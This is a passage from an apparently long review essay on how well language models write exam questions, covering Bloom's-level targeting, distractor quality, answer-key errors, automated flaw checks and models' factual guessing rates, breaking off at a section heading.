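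The study covers two models from one family and tasks in English that mostly use Python. No person checked the rewritten tasks. If the judge rated everything one level too high, the error would cancel out of the mean change but would distort the share in each zone. If the judge responded to added words such as "evaluate", both measures would be distorted.

### Why the findings point in different directions

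Much of the conflict disappears once we separate what models write when the prompt names a level from what they write when it doesn't. Most ChatGPT questions were lower-order in the Hong Kong examination and the pharmacy courses, where the prompts named no level. The same pattern appears outside multiple-choice tests. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) found that most of the verbs in the learning objectives of high-school physics plans from five chatbots belonged to Remember or Understand. Between 48 and 60 percent of the verbs from Gemini and Grok were at Remember.

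Two studies that started from computing students' questions found opposite tendencies. In Liu and colleagues' study, the assistant was given no level and mostly asked Apply questions, even in the two courses where students' own questions were around Analyze, a higher level. In *From Memorization to Creation*, the models had to match a level, and when they missed it, their questions were mostly too high.

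But requests do not always push questions up, since most of the physics questions requested at Analyze landed below it.

The question format is at most a secondary cause of the lean towards recall, because the lesson plans were not multiple-choice and leaned the same way. Both exam studies did use multiple choice, which limits how far a question can overshoot the intended level.

The kind of source material seems to matter more than its level, though nobody has tested this directly. A model that writes from a textbook passage can turn any sentence into a recall question. A finished puzzle contains few facts to recall, so a model has to discard most of it to lower its level but only has to add a requirement to raise it. This would explain why the general model could lower the level of the software faults, which come with explanatory text, but not the contest puzzles. It may also explain why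 models seem to aim low in studies that use topics or passages and high in studies that start from existing tasks.

The largest gap in the evidence is that people did most of the judging in the studies that found a lean towards recall, whereas both 2026 studies relied on language models as judges. In Zhang and Rayz's companion study, several models assigned higher Bloom levels to programming tasks than experts did. In Klausner and Mark, the labelling tool assigned higher levels to some pharmacy questions than the instructor did.

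The teacher in Maity and colleagues' study moved a handful of Analyze questions up to Evaluate, which is some human evidence that models aim too high. Each question moved only one level, so this is not evidence that models overshoot by two levels or more.

Verbs that suggest a high level may account for some of the rest, if automatic judges base their ratings partly on them. In mathematics and programming, "evaluate" often just means "calculate", so "Evaluate the median of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 168" is an Apply question.

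The difference between default and requested output probably explains most of the conflict, and the kind of source probably explains much of the rest. It is unclear how much of the upward shift a panel of teachers would confirm. I expect they would confirm one-level overshoots more often than larger ones.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test all five explanations in one experiment by giving the same models the same topics and changing one thing at a time.

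| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Default or request | Name a level in some prompts and not in others | Questions lean towards recall only when the prompt names no level |
| Question format | Ask for multiple-choice and open questions | Open questions land higher for the same request |
| Source material | Start from a passage or from a finished task | Requests for low levels succeed with passages and fail with tasks |
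| Judge | Have teachers and an automatic judge label the same questions | Leaps become rarer in the teachers' labels |
| Verbs | Require verbs from the target level or from a different one | The automatic judge's labels follow the verbs more than the teachers' do |

Comparing the judges should come first, because the other four depend on it and the questions already exist. Teachers who did not know the target levels could label a random sample of the questions from *From Memorization to Creation*. They should also label the source questions, since a wrong label on either one looks like a shift in level. If about 30 percent of the questions are leaps, a sample of about 320 would be enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points.

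The benchmark *CogBench* is designed to test whether models depend on verbs. It uses 120 textbook passages and asks a model for a question at each of the six levels, first with ordinary instructions and then with verbs from a different level. For example, the model must write an Analyze question using "name" or "list", or a Remember question using "compare". A model that depends on verbs should do much worse with the mismatched ones.

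Its scoring is less useful because it uses fixed rules instead of judges. An Analyze question must mention at least two concepts and include a word such as "between" or "differ", and a Create question needs a model answer of more than 50 words. A question can pass these rules without requiring analysis or invention. The mismatched prompts would be more informative if teachers judged the questions.

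### Why overshooting matters to learners

A question above the intended level can leave a beginner stuck, and it gives the teacher less information. It can still look like a bonus, especially to a teacher who worries that AI-generated questions are shallow. Suppose a teacher wants to check whether a class knows what a median is, and the model writes the question about the firm and the union instead. A student who answers badly may not know the definition, may have miscalculated, or may be unable to build an argument, and the answer may not show which.

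Zhang and Rayz connect the problem to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. To stay within that range, tutoring software has to lower the level of its tasks as well as raise it. It serves a struggling student poorly if they ask for an easier exercise and get one that needs more analysis. Neither 2026 study gave its questions to students, so neither measured how much harm this does.

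Asking the model whether a question suits beginners is unlikely to catch the problem. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had models reason through problems as novices and predict whether real learners would get each step right. The models overestimated the learners' success, even after a second prompt. The paper compares their reasoning to the "expert blind spot", the difficulty experts have in seeing what confuses a beginner. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models could not suppress their own knowledge to imitate a weak student, and that larger models were not reliably better at judging difficulty. Its tests gave the models no examples of real students' mistakes, which might have helped.

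## Why are application and creation questions harder to write?

Human writers find these questions hard too. *Questions for Assessing Higher-Order Cognitive Skills*, a study of biologists who wrote and rated about 40 questions at Apply and above, notes that writing one from scratch can take an instructor a great deal of time. A language model saves most of that drafting time, but an Apply question must still be new to the students, have a correct answer and, if it is multiple choice, include wrong options that tempt people who have misunderstood something. A Create question needs an open task that students can finish and a way to mark answers that its writer did not foresee. Researchers have tested models on some of these requirements, but the evidence on others is indirect.

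### New to whom?

*Constructing Multiple-Choice Items to Measure Higher-Order Thinking* (Scully, 2017) describes application as solving problems in contexts that are new but have a familiar structure. Whether a context is new depends on the class. A question asking for the mean and median of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 168 is an Apply question for students who know both procedures and have never seen the list. If their teacher worked through the same list on the board last week, they can answer the identically worded question from memory by writing "60 and 34".

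New numbers, such as 41, 43, 45, 47 and 174, would solve that problem because students would have to calculate again (the mean is 70 and the median 45). To make them choose a method as well, the teacher could list some rents and ask what a newcomer should expect to pay. This works only if the class has not already done the same exercise with house prices.

Even people who know the lesson disagree about whether a question is new to students. The biologists discussed a genetics question that students could solve with a Punnett square, a grid that shows which traits offspring can inherit. One rater leaned towards calling it lower-order because students had drawn so many of these grids, but conceded when a colleague pointed out that students first had to decide how to approach the problem. The raters never agreed on another question, about copying DNA. They all knew that the preceding slides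 contained the relevant material, but some thought students would simply find the answer there and others thought they would struggle. A model given only the topic name has no record of what students were taught, so it can only guess whether a question will be new to them.

This guessing may cause models' trouble with Apply, but that is still a conjecture. No experiment seems to have compared how many Apply questions a model writes with and without a record of what a class has covered. The nearest evidence concerns students. *A Familiar(ity) Problem* used the slides of earlier courses to sort exam questions by how familiar their content was. In most of the class sections, students did better on very familiar content, but no better on moderately familiar content than on unfamiliar content. When instructors or former students judged familiarity instead, the advantage was no longer statistically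 significant, though the instructors sorted only some of the questions. Familiarity can therefore make a question easier, but these results don't show whether it changed the kind of thinking students did.

### The right answer and the tempting wrong ones

A model can copy the answer to a recall question from a textbook, but it has to work out the answer to a new Apply question. Gemini's football question, which had the wrong launch angle, failed at this step. Wrong answers are a documented fault of generated questions, but this obstacle has shrunk faster than the others because models of late 2026 can solve problems well beyond any school syllabus.

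Writing distractors requires a different kind of knowledge, and distractors can change a question's level. Scully compares two nursing questions about Parkinson's disease. One asks which finding is characteristic, and a student who remembers the shuffling walk can answer it. The other describes a home visit and asks which observation matters most for the patient's care. The answer is the loose rugs, which a patient with a shuffling walk could trip over. The distractors, such as the patient gripping the arms of his chair, could also matter for his care, so the student has to weigh them. With absurd distractors, the same scenario would test very little.

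Writing good distractors requires knowing which mistakes students make. In the median question above, the numbers are already in order, so a student who doesn't know to sort them still gets 34. If the list were 36, 168, 30, 34, 32, that student would choose 30, the number in the middle of the list. The writer needs to know about this mistake to scramble the list and include 30 as an option.

An early study, *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024), found that generated distractors were mathematically valid but often missed real students' common errors. For a cube-root question, the model based its distractors on multiplying by 3 or writing a 3 after the number.

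Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, tested directly whether models can predict students' mistakes, using records from an American platform for school mathematics. One student, asked how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder would make at ¾ cup per batch, answered 27 instead of 12. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked four open models from 2024 and 2025 which wrong option students chose most often. The models scored 47.9 percent, against 35.8 percent for random guessing. When asked which wrong option students chose least often, they scored 15 points below chance. Longer reasoning didn't help. The version of Qwen3-Next that writes out its reasoning had the lowest accuracy at predicting distractors, 20.5 percent.

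Asking models to act as students gives a similar result. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models played students of different abilities, and their answers predicted how hard real students found a question, with correlations of up to 0.82. But the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31 to 47 percent of questions, modestly above chance.

A model may also invent a mistake that no student would make. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave models a problem and a student's wrong answer and asked them to write the reasoning of a confident seventh-grader who had made one plausible error. On a problem about plastic spoons, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reached the correct answer, 10, then added a step that changed it to the student's answer, 4.

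Models may contain more information about students' errors than their distractors suggest. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six small models from 2024. After a model had read a question and a wrong option, the classifier identified which of 23 misconceptions lay behind the option 41 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent for always naming the most common misconception. Accuracy was almost as high when the model had read only the question, so some of it may come from the type of question rather than from any representation of students' errors. The researchers did not test whether the models use this information when they write.

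### Do students choose the generated distractors?

Examiners usually call a distractor non-functioning if fewer than 5 percent of students choose it. Three medical tests compared distractors from AI-assisted and human-written questions:

- In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 47 of 100 AI distractors were non-functioning, compared with 35 of 100 human ones. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04, but a standard two-sided test on these counts gives about 0.08.
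- In *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments*, only one of 25 AI questions had three working distractors, compared with six of 25 from human experts. The published chi-square of 26.2 treats percentages as if they were counts. The real counts give 6.6 and a p-value of about 0.04, so the evidence is much weaker than it looks.
- In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, 17 of 30 AI-assisted questions had three or four non-functioning distractors, compared with 13 of 30 from educators. That gap could easily be due to chance, and people had edited the AI questions first.

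All three differ in the same direction, so AI distractors are probably somewhat weaker. But the counts cover whole sets of questions, so they do not show that weak distractors harm Apply questions more than Remember questions. This is plausible, because a student who can rule out the wrong options doesn't need to apply anything, but these counts don't test it.

Models write better distractors when they are told what students get wrong. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, short descriptions of 30 known misconceptions about Python. For each one, the model wrote two questions that included a wrong answer a student with that misconception would give. The researchers checked all 60 questions by hand and had to revise only four to fit the descriptions better. This suggests that a strong model can reliably turn a known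 mistake into a distractor, though students will not necessarily fall for it.

Prompting can help even without such a list. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports more plausible distractors when the prompt includes examples and the model reasons before it writes. It also warns that a plausible distractor may be a correct answer. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models' distractors resembled each other more than they resembled human-written ones, so asking several models for options may add less variety than a teacher would hope.

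### Can a multiple-choice question test Create?

Most university guidance says that multiple-choice questions can't test the Create level. Vanderbilt University describes Evaluate, the level below Create, as the highest level that multiple choice can really measure, and Stony Brook University's *Multiple Choice Questions* advises instructors to use other methods for objectives about creation. The usual reason is that students pick an option and produce nothing. Scully distinguishes convergent thinking, which uses existing knowledge to reach a settled answer, from divergent thinking, which has no settled answer. A question with one correct answer seems to rule out divergent thinking.

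The reply is that multiple choice can test parts of the work. Instead of asking students to make a plan, the question can ask them to select the best of several plans. Suppose the firm with five salaries wants a measure of typical pay that uses more of the data than the median but moves less than the mean when the top salary rises. Students choose from these options:

- the point halfway between the lowest and highest salaries
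- the average after dropping the lowest and highest salaries
- the difference between the highest and lowest salaries
- the middle salary

The correct answer is the average after dropping the lowest and highest salaries. To find it, students must check each proposal against two requirements, a skill needed to design a statistic. But a student who would never have thought of dropping the extremes can still answer correctly, which is why Scully, who describes this technique, calls it "pseudo-assessment". The question tests whether students can judge a design, which belongs to Evaluate, so labelling it Create would mislead a teacher about what the class can do.

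Scully's wider defence of multiple-choice questions has better support. When researchers compared multiple-choice and written questions at the same taxonomic level, students' scores on the two correlated moderately to strongly. Earlier studies had often compared recall-level multiple-choice questions with more demanding written ones. But this evidence only covers levels up to Analyze, because studies have found very few multiple-choice questions at Evaluate or Create.

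### Marking answers that nobody expected

An open Create task avoids the problem of supplied answers, but someone has to mark whatever students produce. The open version of the salary question, for example, asks for a measure that moves less than the mean when one salary changes. The expected answer is the trimmed mean (the average without the highest and lowest salaries). If the top salary rises from 168 to 268, the mean rises by 20 and the trimmed mean stays at 34, as intended. But if the middle salary rises from 34 to 35, the mean rises by 0.2 and the trimmed mean by 0.33. The expected answer is then wrong, so the writer has to specify that the top salary is the one that changes.

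Another student might propose 47, the point halfway between the mean and the median. It uses all the data and moves half as much as the mean when the top salary rises. But four of the five employees earn 36 or less, so 47 is a strange figure for typical pay. The question needs a scoring guide that specifies whether this answer earns full marks, and if a model writes only the question, the teacher has to write the guide.

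Teachers are uneasy about questions with several good answers. The biologists disagreed over a question that asked which features of a fossil jaw were informative. A beginner could defend most of the options. One instructor thought multiple-choice questions should have a single correct answer, while the other liked that this one made students commit to an answer and started a discussion. Five of seven raters did not count another such question as higher-order, even though they had argued over its evidence at length.

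This may be one reason judges reject so many generated Create questions as unanswerable. A judge who expects one correct answer could reject good open-ended tasks along with vague ones. This is also conjecture, but researchers could check it by asking judges why they rejected each question.

### Eighty design problems

Suleiman, Hou and Raida (2026) report the most detailed test of open tasks in *LLM-Generated Design Problems for Assessing Higher-Order Thinking in Project-Based Learning*. They wanted to find out whether computing students who had built a project could use its ideas elsewhere. Their design problems present a short scenario and ask for a design in a few sentences or a paragraph, within 30 minutes. All 31 instructors they surveyed thought such problems could be useful, nine of them with reservations, but only two described using anything similar.

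The researchers chose four course projects: a service that checks whether a password has leaked, an online tic-tac-toe game, improvements to the teaching platform Moodle, and an app that recognises users by how they swipe. GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) each wrote ten problems per project, 80 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, which works through a task at length before answering. The prompt described the project and its learning objectives, asked for a different scenario, and ruled out technical terms that would hint at the solution.

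One of the good problems came from the swiping app. A company wants to detect early decline in older people's fine motor skills from the way they use their phones. Students must propose what data to capture, how to store it, and how to tell a long-term change from a person's normal behaviour.

Two of the researchers rated each of the 80 problems on five criteria, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. Both raters gave 40 of the problems full marks on all five criteria.

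| Criterion | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic scenario that helps students transfer what they know | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Fit with learning objectives | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Demand for higher-order thinking | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Feasible in 30 minutes | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Only the differences in scenario quality and feasibility were statistically significant. Both models scored almost full marks for higher-order thinking, but the raters judged only whether a problem required it and did not assign a Bloom's level. They also rated output from their own prompt, and their agreement on higher-order thinking was moderate (weighted kappa of 0.49).

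The models had difficulty inventing new scenarios, and 13 problems had one too close to the students' own project. One problem described the same swiping app that the students had just built, so they could describe their own work instead of adapting it. The prompt had described the project and asked for something different, so giving a model information about a class does not guarantee that the model will use it. GPT-4o probably wrote most of these 13 problems, since it lost nearly eight times as many marks for scenarios as Gemini did.

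Another 16 problems left the expected scope unclear, for example whether students should improve an existing system or design a new one. Nine problems covered only one part of a system, six needed too much technical detail for a short test, and four gave away the solution.

The researchers then used the problems with 78 students in three courses. Each student answered a highly rated problem and rated another from the full set. Scores averaged 6.64 and 7.60 out of 8 in the two courses where students typed their answers, but 3.93 in the course where they wrote on paper. Students who wrote on paper averaged about 45 words, compared with 126 and 155 in the other two courses. Longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.67), which may mean that the marking guide rewarded length as well as good design. The researchers, not the models, wrote the guide and marked the answers.

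Marks on the design problems barely correlated with project grades, and 28 percent of students had high project grades but failed the design problem. Suleiman and colleagues suggest that the problems measure something the projects miss. That may be true, but handwriting could explain many of these failures, since most of the students who failed were probably in the paper course, where the average mark was just below the pass mark.

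Students and experts also disagreed about individual problems, with slightly worse than chance agreement (a kappa of −0.11) on the 39 that both groups rated. Students found the problems less feasible than the experts did, although those who typed finished in 10 to 14 minutes on average. Students saw no difference in quality between the two models.

### Would a stronger model do better?

Stronger models help with some of these obstacles. They solve the problems they set more reliably, and the reasoning model in the design study wrote better scenarios and kept tasks to a manageable size. The newest model in that comparison was from 2025, so current models may repeat the students' own project even less often.

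Models' ability to predict what students will find hard has not improved as much as their ability to solve questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compared models' difficulty estimates with real results on four sets of exam questions. The average rank correlation was 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. On SAT mathematics, it was 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-3.5, which is much weaker at mathematics. Part of this weakness depends on the prompt, because GPT-5's average rose to 0.47 when researchers combined its estimates from several prompts, including prompts to imagine weak, average or strong students. *Take Out Your Calculators* also found that models with weaker mathematics mostly simulated students more realistically. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

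However well a model solves problems, someone has to give it details such as which data set a teacher used in class or which mistake half the students made in last week's quiz. For *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4 the lecture transcripts and the most common wrong answer to each quiz question, and asked it to work out what students had misunderstood. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (2025) builds distractors from each student's own past answers, on the grounds that options written for a whole group miss individual errors. Both approaches need a record of students' earlier work, which a teacher running a course for the first time doesn't have.

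## How often are generated questions wrong or badly built?

A question can match its target level and suit the class but still be wrong. Researchers often report a single error rate for several kinds of fault. Some faults teach students something false and others only give away the answer, so it helps to separate them before comparing rates.

### What can go wrong with an item

These invented examples use the five salaries from earlier (30, 32, 34, 36 and 168).

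| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in the stem | "The mean ignores extreme values. What is the mean of the five salaries?" Key: 60 | The key is right, but the stem teaches something false. |
| Wrong key | "What is the median of 36, 168, 30, 34 and 32?" Key: 30 | The median is 34. The item rewards students who forget to sort the list. |
| Two correct options | "Which measure changes less than the mean when the top salary rises?" Options: median, trimmed mean, range, total | The median and the trimmed mean are both correct. |
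| No correct option | "What is the median of 30, 32, 34 and 36?" Options: 32, 34, 36, 132 | The median is 33. |

A wrong answer key does the most damage to a test, because students who know the material lose the mark and those who make the expected mistake gain it.

A model can also write a question that students cannot answer from the source passage. For example, it might ask whether pay has risen when the passage lists only this year's salaries. Other questions have outdated answers. The answer to a question about the minimum wage may have been right when someone wrote the web page the model learned from, but wrong by the time students see the question.

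Some item-writing flaws give away part of the answer. Chen, Choa and colleagues, in *Using AI to Create, Assess & Align Multiple Choice Questions*, give the example of a question whose stem ends "is most likely to be a" and whose options include "Alumni". Students can rule that option out because it is plural, without knowing the topic. Most flaw checklists also include items with two correct options, which subject experts usually count as inaccurate. Flaw rates and inaccuracy rates therefore overlap, and adding them would count some items twice.

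### How many questions contain an error?

Lopiano and colleagues cite early studies of ChatGPT, including one of GPT-3.5, in which 12 to 25 percent of questions had problems such as inaccurate, vague or misleading content. Their own anatomy and embryology questions, which ChatGPT 4.0 wrote in 2024 and 2025 without any source text, did no better. Of the first 300 questions, 20 percent were judged inaccurate, as were 29.5 percent of the 210 from the revised prompts. Two anatomy faculty members judged all 510 without knowing which prompt had produced each one, and disagreed on only 20. They counted a question as accurate if its information was correct and one option was clearly the best, so these rates combine all the faults in the table.

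Most of the failures were questions with more than one correct answer. One asked which embryonic structure gives rise to the bones and connective tissues of the limb, and its options included both "lateral plate mesoderm" and "somatic mesoderm", which is a layer of the lateral plate mesoderm. Other questions had answer keys that were only partly right. ChatGPT gave the sinus venosus as the structure that becomes the right atrium of the heart, but it forms only the smooth-walled part. A few keys were false, such as those in several questions that said the forebrain develops from the telencephalon, when the telencephalon develops from the forebrain.

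In the Hong Kong examination too, ChatGPT-4o made factual mistakes less often than it wrote questions with several correct answers or none. Six percent of its questions had factual mistakes, compared with 4 percent of the experts' questions.

ChatGPT was better at following the style of the American medical licensing exams than at getting the content right. Nearly all its anatomy questions were grammatical, with options of similar length and kind. Its main stylistic fault was repeating a word from the stem in the correct answer, which lets an alert student guess what to pick. It did this in 15 percent of the first set and 15.7 percent of the second, even though three of the seven revised prompts included an instruction to avoid such clues.

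*Can AI Write MCQs?* (Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues, 2026) looks more favourable to AI, but it measures ratings rather than how often questions are flawed. Twenty-seven nurse educators rated 25 questions from GPT-4 and 25 from educators, all for graduate nursing courses, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's questions scored slightly higher in most of the eight categories. The lead was statistically significant for cognitive level, relevance of the scenario and fit with the course's objectives.

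None of the eight categories covers whether the answer key is correct. Before the raters saw the questions, the researchers had checked that each had a single best answer. Experts had refined GPT-4's questions over several rounds, while educators had reviewed each of their own questions once. The ratings therefore apply to edited questions and don't show how often GPT-4's drafts contain errors.

### How people and software count flaws

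Checking items for flaws by hand is slow, and the results depend heavily on the reader, as the paediatric exam items showed. Software is faster and can easily check whether the key is the longest option, whether it repeats a word from the stem, or whether an option contains "never". Implausible distractors and second correct answers are harder to detect, and newer tools use a language model for some of these checks.

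In *Towards AI-Assisted Multiple Choice Question Generation and Quality Evaluation at Scale* (2023), Hwang, Challagundla and colleagues checked generated questions for item-writing flaws and had subject experts review them. GPT-3.5 wrote the introductory chemistry and biology questions for named Bloom's levels, with no examples in the prompt. A classifier built on RoBERTa, an earlier language model, then labelled each question's level. GPT-3.5 could write higher-order questions, especially at Evaluate, but quality fell as the level rose, and the experts' judgments differed from the software's results.

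A 2024 follow-up by some of the same researchers shows how large the difference can be. GPT-4 wrote 250 biology questions from textbook excerpts, and experts rated 150 of them. The software checked 19 possible flaws and rejected any question with two or more. Chen, Choa and colleagues report the comparison in percentages, from which the counts follow:

| | Software accepts | Software rejects | Total |
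|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: usable | 46 | 78 | 124 |
| Experts: not usable | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Total | 53 | 97 | 150 |

(One of their percentages, 87.79, fits no set of counts and should probably be 86.79.)

The software agreed with the experts on 65 of the 150 questions, or 43 percent. It caught 19 of the 26 unusable questions, but it also rejected most of the usable ones. If a teacher kept only the questions it accepted, 87 percent would be usable, compared with 83 percent of all 150.

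Part of the disagreement may arise because "usable" included questions that needed minor edits. An expert might fix a question with two small flaws in a minute. The number of flaws may be a better guide to how much editing a question needs than to whether it is worth keeping.

Perich and Rajasekhar (2026), in *A Cross-Disciplinary Study Evaluating the Effectiveness of GenAI created Multiple Choice Questions*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, to write 1,252 questions from sections of online textbooks in computing, data science and mathematics. They classified 77.7 percent as ready for the classroom, meaning that flaw-counting software found at most one flaw and the question fitted the section's learning objectives. Another 19.2 percent fitted the objectives but had more than one flaw.

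Both parts of that test are lenient. The software's accuracy category checks only for absolute words such as "always" and for more than one correct answer, so a question whose only marked answer is wrong would pass. Perich and Rajasekhar used GPT-4.1-mini to infer the learning objectives and to judge whether its own questions fitted them. They work for zyBooks, the publisher whose textbooks and question-writing tool they tested, but still report that the model's questions failed the accuracy checks more often than questions by subject experts. The experts' questions failed 1.1 percent of the time.

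The experts' questions failed on clarity more often than the generated ones, at 5.3 percent compared with 2.5 percent. Perich and Rajasekhar cite an analysis of 1,019 human-written general chemistry questions in which 83 percent had at least one flaw. A flaw rate for generated questions therefore means little unless the same people or software have also checked human questions from the same course.

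### Do errors rise with the level?

In anatomy, generated questions seem to be wrong more often when they are higher-order. Accuracy fell by almost ten points when Lopiano and colleagues asked for such questions, which the researchers describe as a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. A drop that large would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.01 if the questions are treated as independent).

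The figures for the six organ systems make this explanation doubtful. In the second round, more than half of the musculoskeletal, digestive and nervous system questions were higher-order, and 71 percent were accurate. Among the cardiovascular, respiratory and urinary questions, only 27 percent were higher-order, and 70 percent were accurate. Accuracy fell from 76 to 63 percent for the urinary questions, though only one of the 35 was higher-order. For the cardiovascular questions, accuracy rose from 66 to 86 percent as the higher-order share rose from zero to 46 percent.

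The drop may instead have come from the detailed patient descriptions that the revised prompts asked for, since each added detail could make a second option defensible. The number of inaccurate questions among the 86 higher-order ones would test this, but Lopiano and colleagues do not report it.

Two studies of answering, both with models from early 2023, seem to disagree on whether higher levels cause more mistakes. Choi (2023), in *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool*, gave GPT-3.5 78 pharmacology questions from a Korean medical exam, each with four different prompts:

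| Type of question | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 44 | 86.4% |
| Interpretation | 20 | 77.5% |
| Problem-solving | 14 | 41.1% |

The last figure comes from 56 answers to only 14 questions, so GPT-3.5's true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 20 to 66 percent. Even 66 percent is below the plausible range for recall, which starts at about 73 percent, so the decline was probably real for that model. Choi alone assigned the levels. About half of the model's faulty explanations contained wrong information, and the rest had reasoning errors, including mistakes in arithmetic and unit conversion.

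In *Assessing ChatGPT’s Mastery of Bloom’s Taxonomy Using Psychosomatic Medicine Exam Questions* (2024), Herrmann-Werner, Festl-Wietek and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 307 questions from German medical school exams in March 2023. It answered 93 percent correctly with a detailed prompt and 91 percent with a short one. They then sorted the faulty reasoning behind its wrong answers by Bloom's level and found 29 errors at Remember, 23 at Understand, 15 at Apply and one at Evaluate.

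The error labels describe the step at which GPT-4's reasoning failed, and a question at any level can fail at the recall step. The labels therefore don't show that GPT-4 had more trouble with recall questions than with higher-level ones. In one case, a man had had physical complaints without an organic cause for ten months, and GPT-4 diagnosed somatization disorder, which requires symptoms for at least two years. The student has to apply diagnostic criteria to a patient, but the researchers labelled the error Remember because GPT-4 had left out one of the criteria. They also did not classify the 307 questions by level, so error rates can't be calculated for each level.

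Choi's result is therefore the only direct evidence here that wrong answers become more common at higher levels, and it comes from a model now several generations old. There is somewhat more evidence that quality declines. Hwang and colleagues and Maity and colleagues both found weaker questions at higher levels, though they also used older models, from 2023.

### Does a model that can answer questions write good ones?

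A model usually writes the answer key along with the question, so its ability to answer the question matters. If GPT-4 had written the case about the man with ten months of symptoms, it would probably have made somatization disorder the key. A model can make this easier when it writes the question itself, by choosing a problem it knows how to solve or by starting from an answer and building the question around it.

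A model answering exam questions doesn't have to make sure that exactly one option is correct, because examiners have already done that. Herrmann-Werner and colleagues even removed three ambiguous questions before the test. A model that writes a question has to rule out the other options itself. It can be excellent at picking the best of five options and still write a question with two good ones, which was the most common error in the anatomy questions. A high exam score is also no evidence that a model's questions are at the right level or have tempting distractors.

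Current models do much better on exams than the models in these two studies. Knowledge tests have become too easy to distinguish the best models. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, replaced these tests in its main ranking with harder business tasks. A leading model of late 2026 would very probably solve most of Choi's 14 problem-solving questions, although there seems to be no published rerun. Wrong answer keys on standard material should therefore be rarer now than in 2023, but better exam scores are weaker evidence that fewer questions now have a second correct answer.

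### What happens when the model doesn't know?

When a teacher asks for questions without supplying a source text, every fact in them comes from what the model learned in training, unless it searches the web. Leading models still often state something false when they lack the fact they need. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with difficult factual questions in fields such as health, law and engineering. Its hallucination rate is a guessing rate:

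Guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

In November 2026 the guessing rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 59 percent gives about 18 wrong answers. The other 12 are partial answers or refusals.

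Other models guess much less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from which the missing figures in this table follow approximately:

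| Model | Right, of all questions | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 14–24% |

The last column matters most to a teacher because it shows the share of confident answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.2 has the most knowledge of the five models, but a fact it states on this test is about three times as likely to be false as one from Gemini 4 Argon, which has far less knowledge and usually doesn't answer when its confidence is low.

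These rates are probably too high for ordinary school topics, because the firm removed questions that most models could answer, and a model that writes its own questions can choose facts it is likely to get right. ChatGPT seems to have done this in the anatomy study, where eight questions relied on the same textbook link between the "double bubble sign" on an X-ray and a blocked duodenum. The risk is greater for a specialist course, a local subject or a recent change in the law, where the model may have few reliable facts to choose from. A request for ten questions also doesn't prompt the model to report that it has reliable material for only six. Nobody appears to have measured how far the guessing rate for answering questions applies to writing them.

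In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Guessing has since become less common, but progress is uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and two months later the rate for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent.

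A model's references are not a safe check on their own. When Choi asked GPT-3.5 to support its answers with references, 148 of the 152 titles it gave were incorrect. Current models with web search should do far better, but the teacher still has to open each source and find the fact in it.

Giving a model a good source makes up for knowledge it lacks, but its questions may still have other faults. For the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, a method the firm chose partly to avoid ambiguity. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the set in October, it still had to revise ambiguous and erroneous questions.

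## How do generated questions perform when students answer them?

Experts can check a question's facts, wording and answer key by reading it. Students' answers show how hard the question is and whether students who know the material do better on it than those who don't. A question can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so expert approval and student responses are separate kinds of evidence.

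### What experts and students each miss

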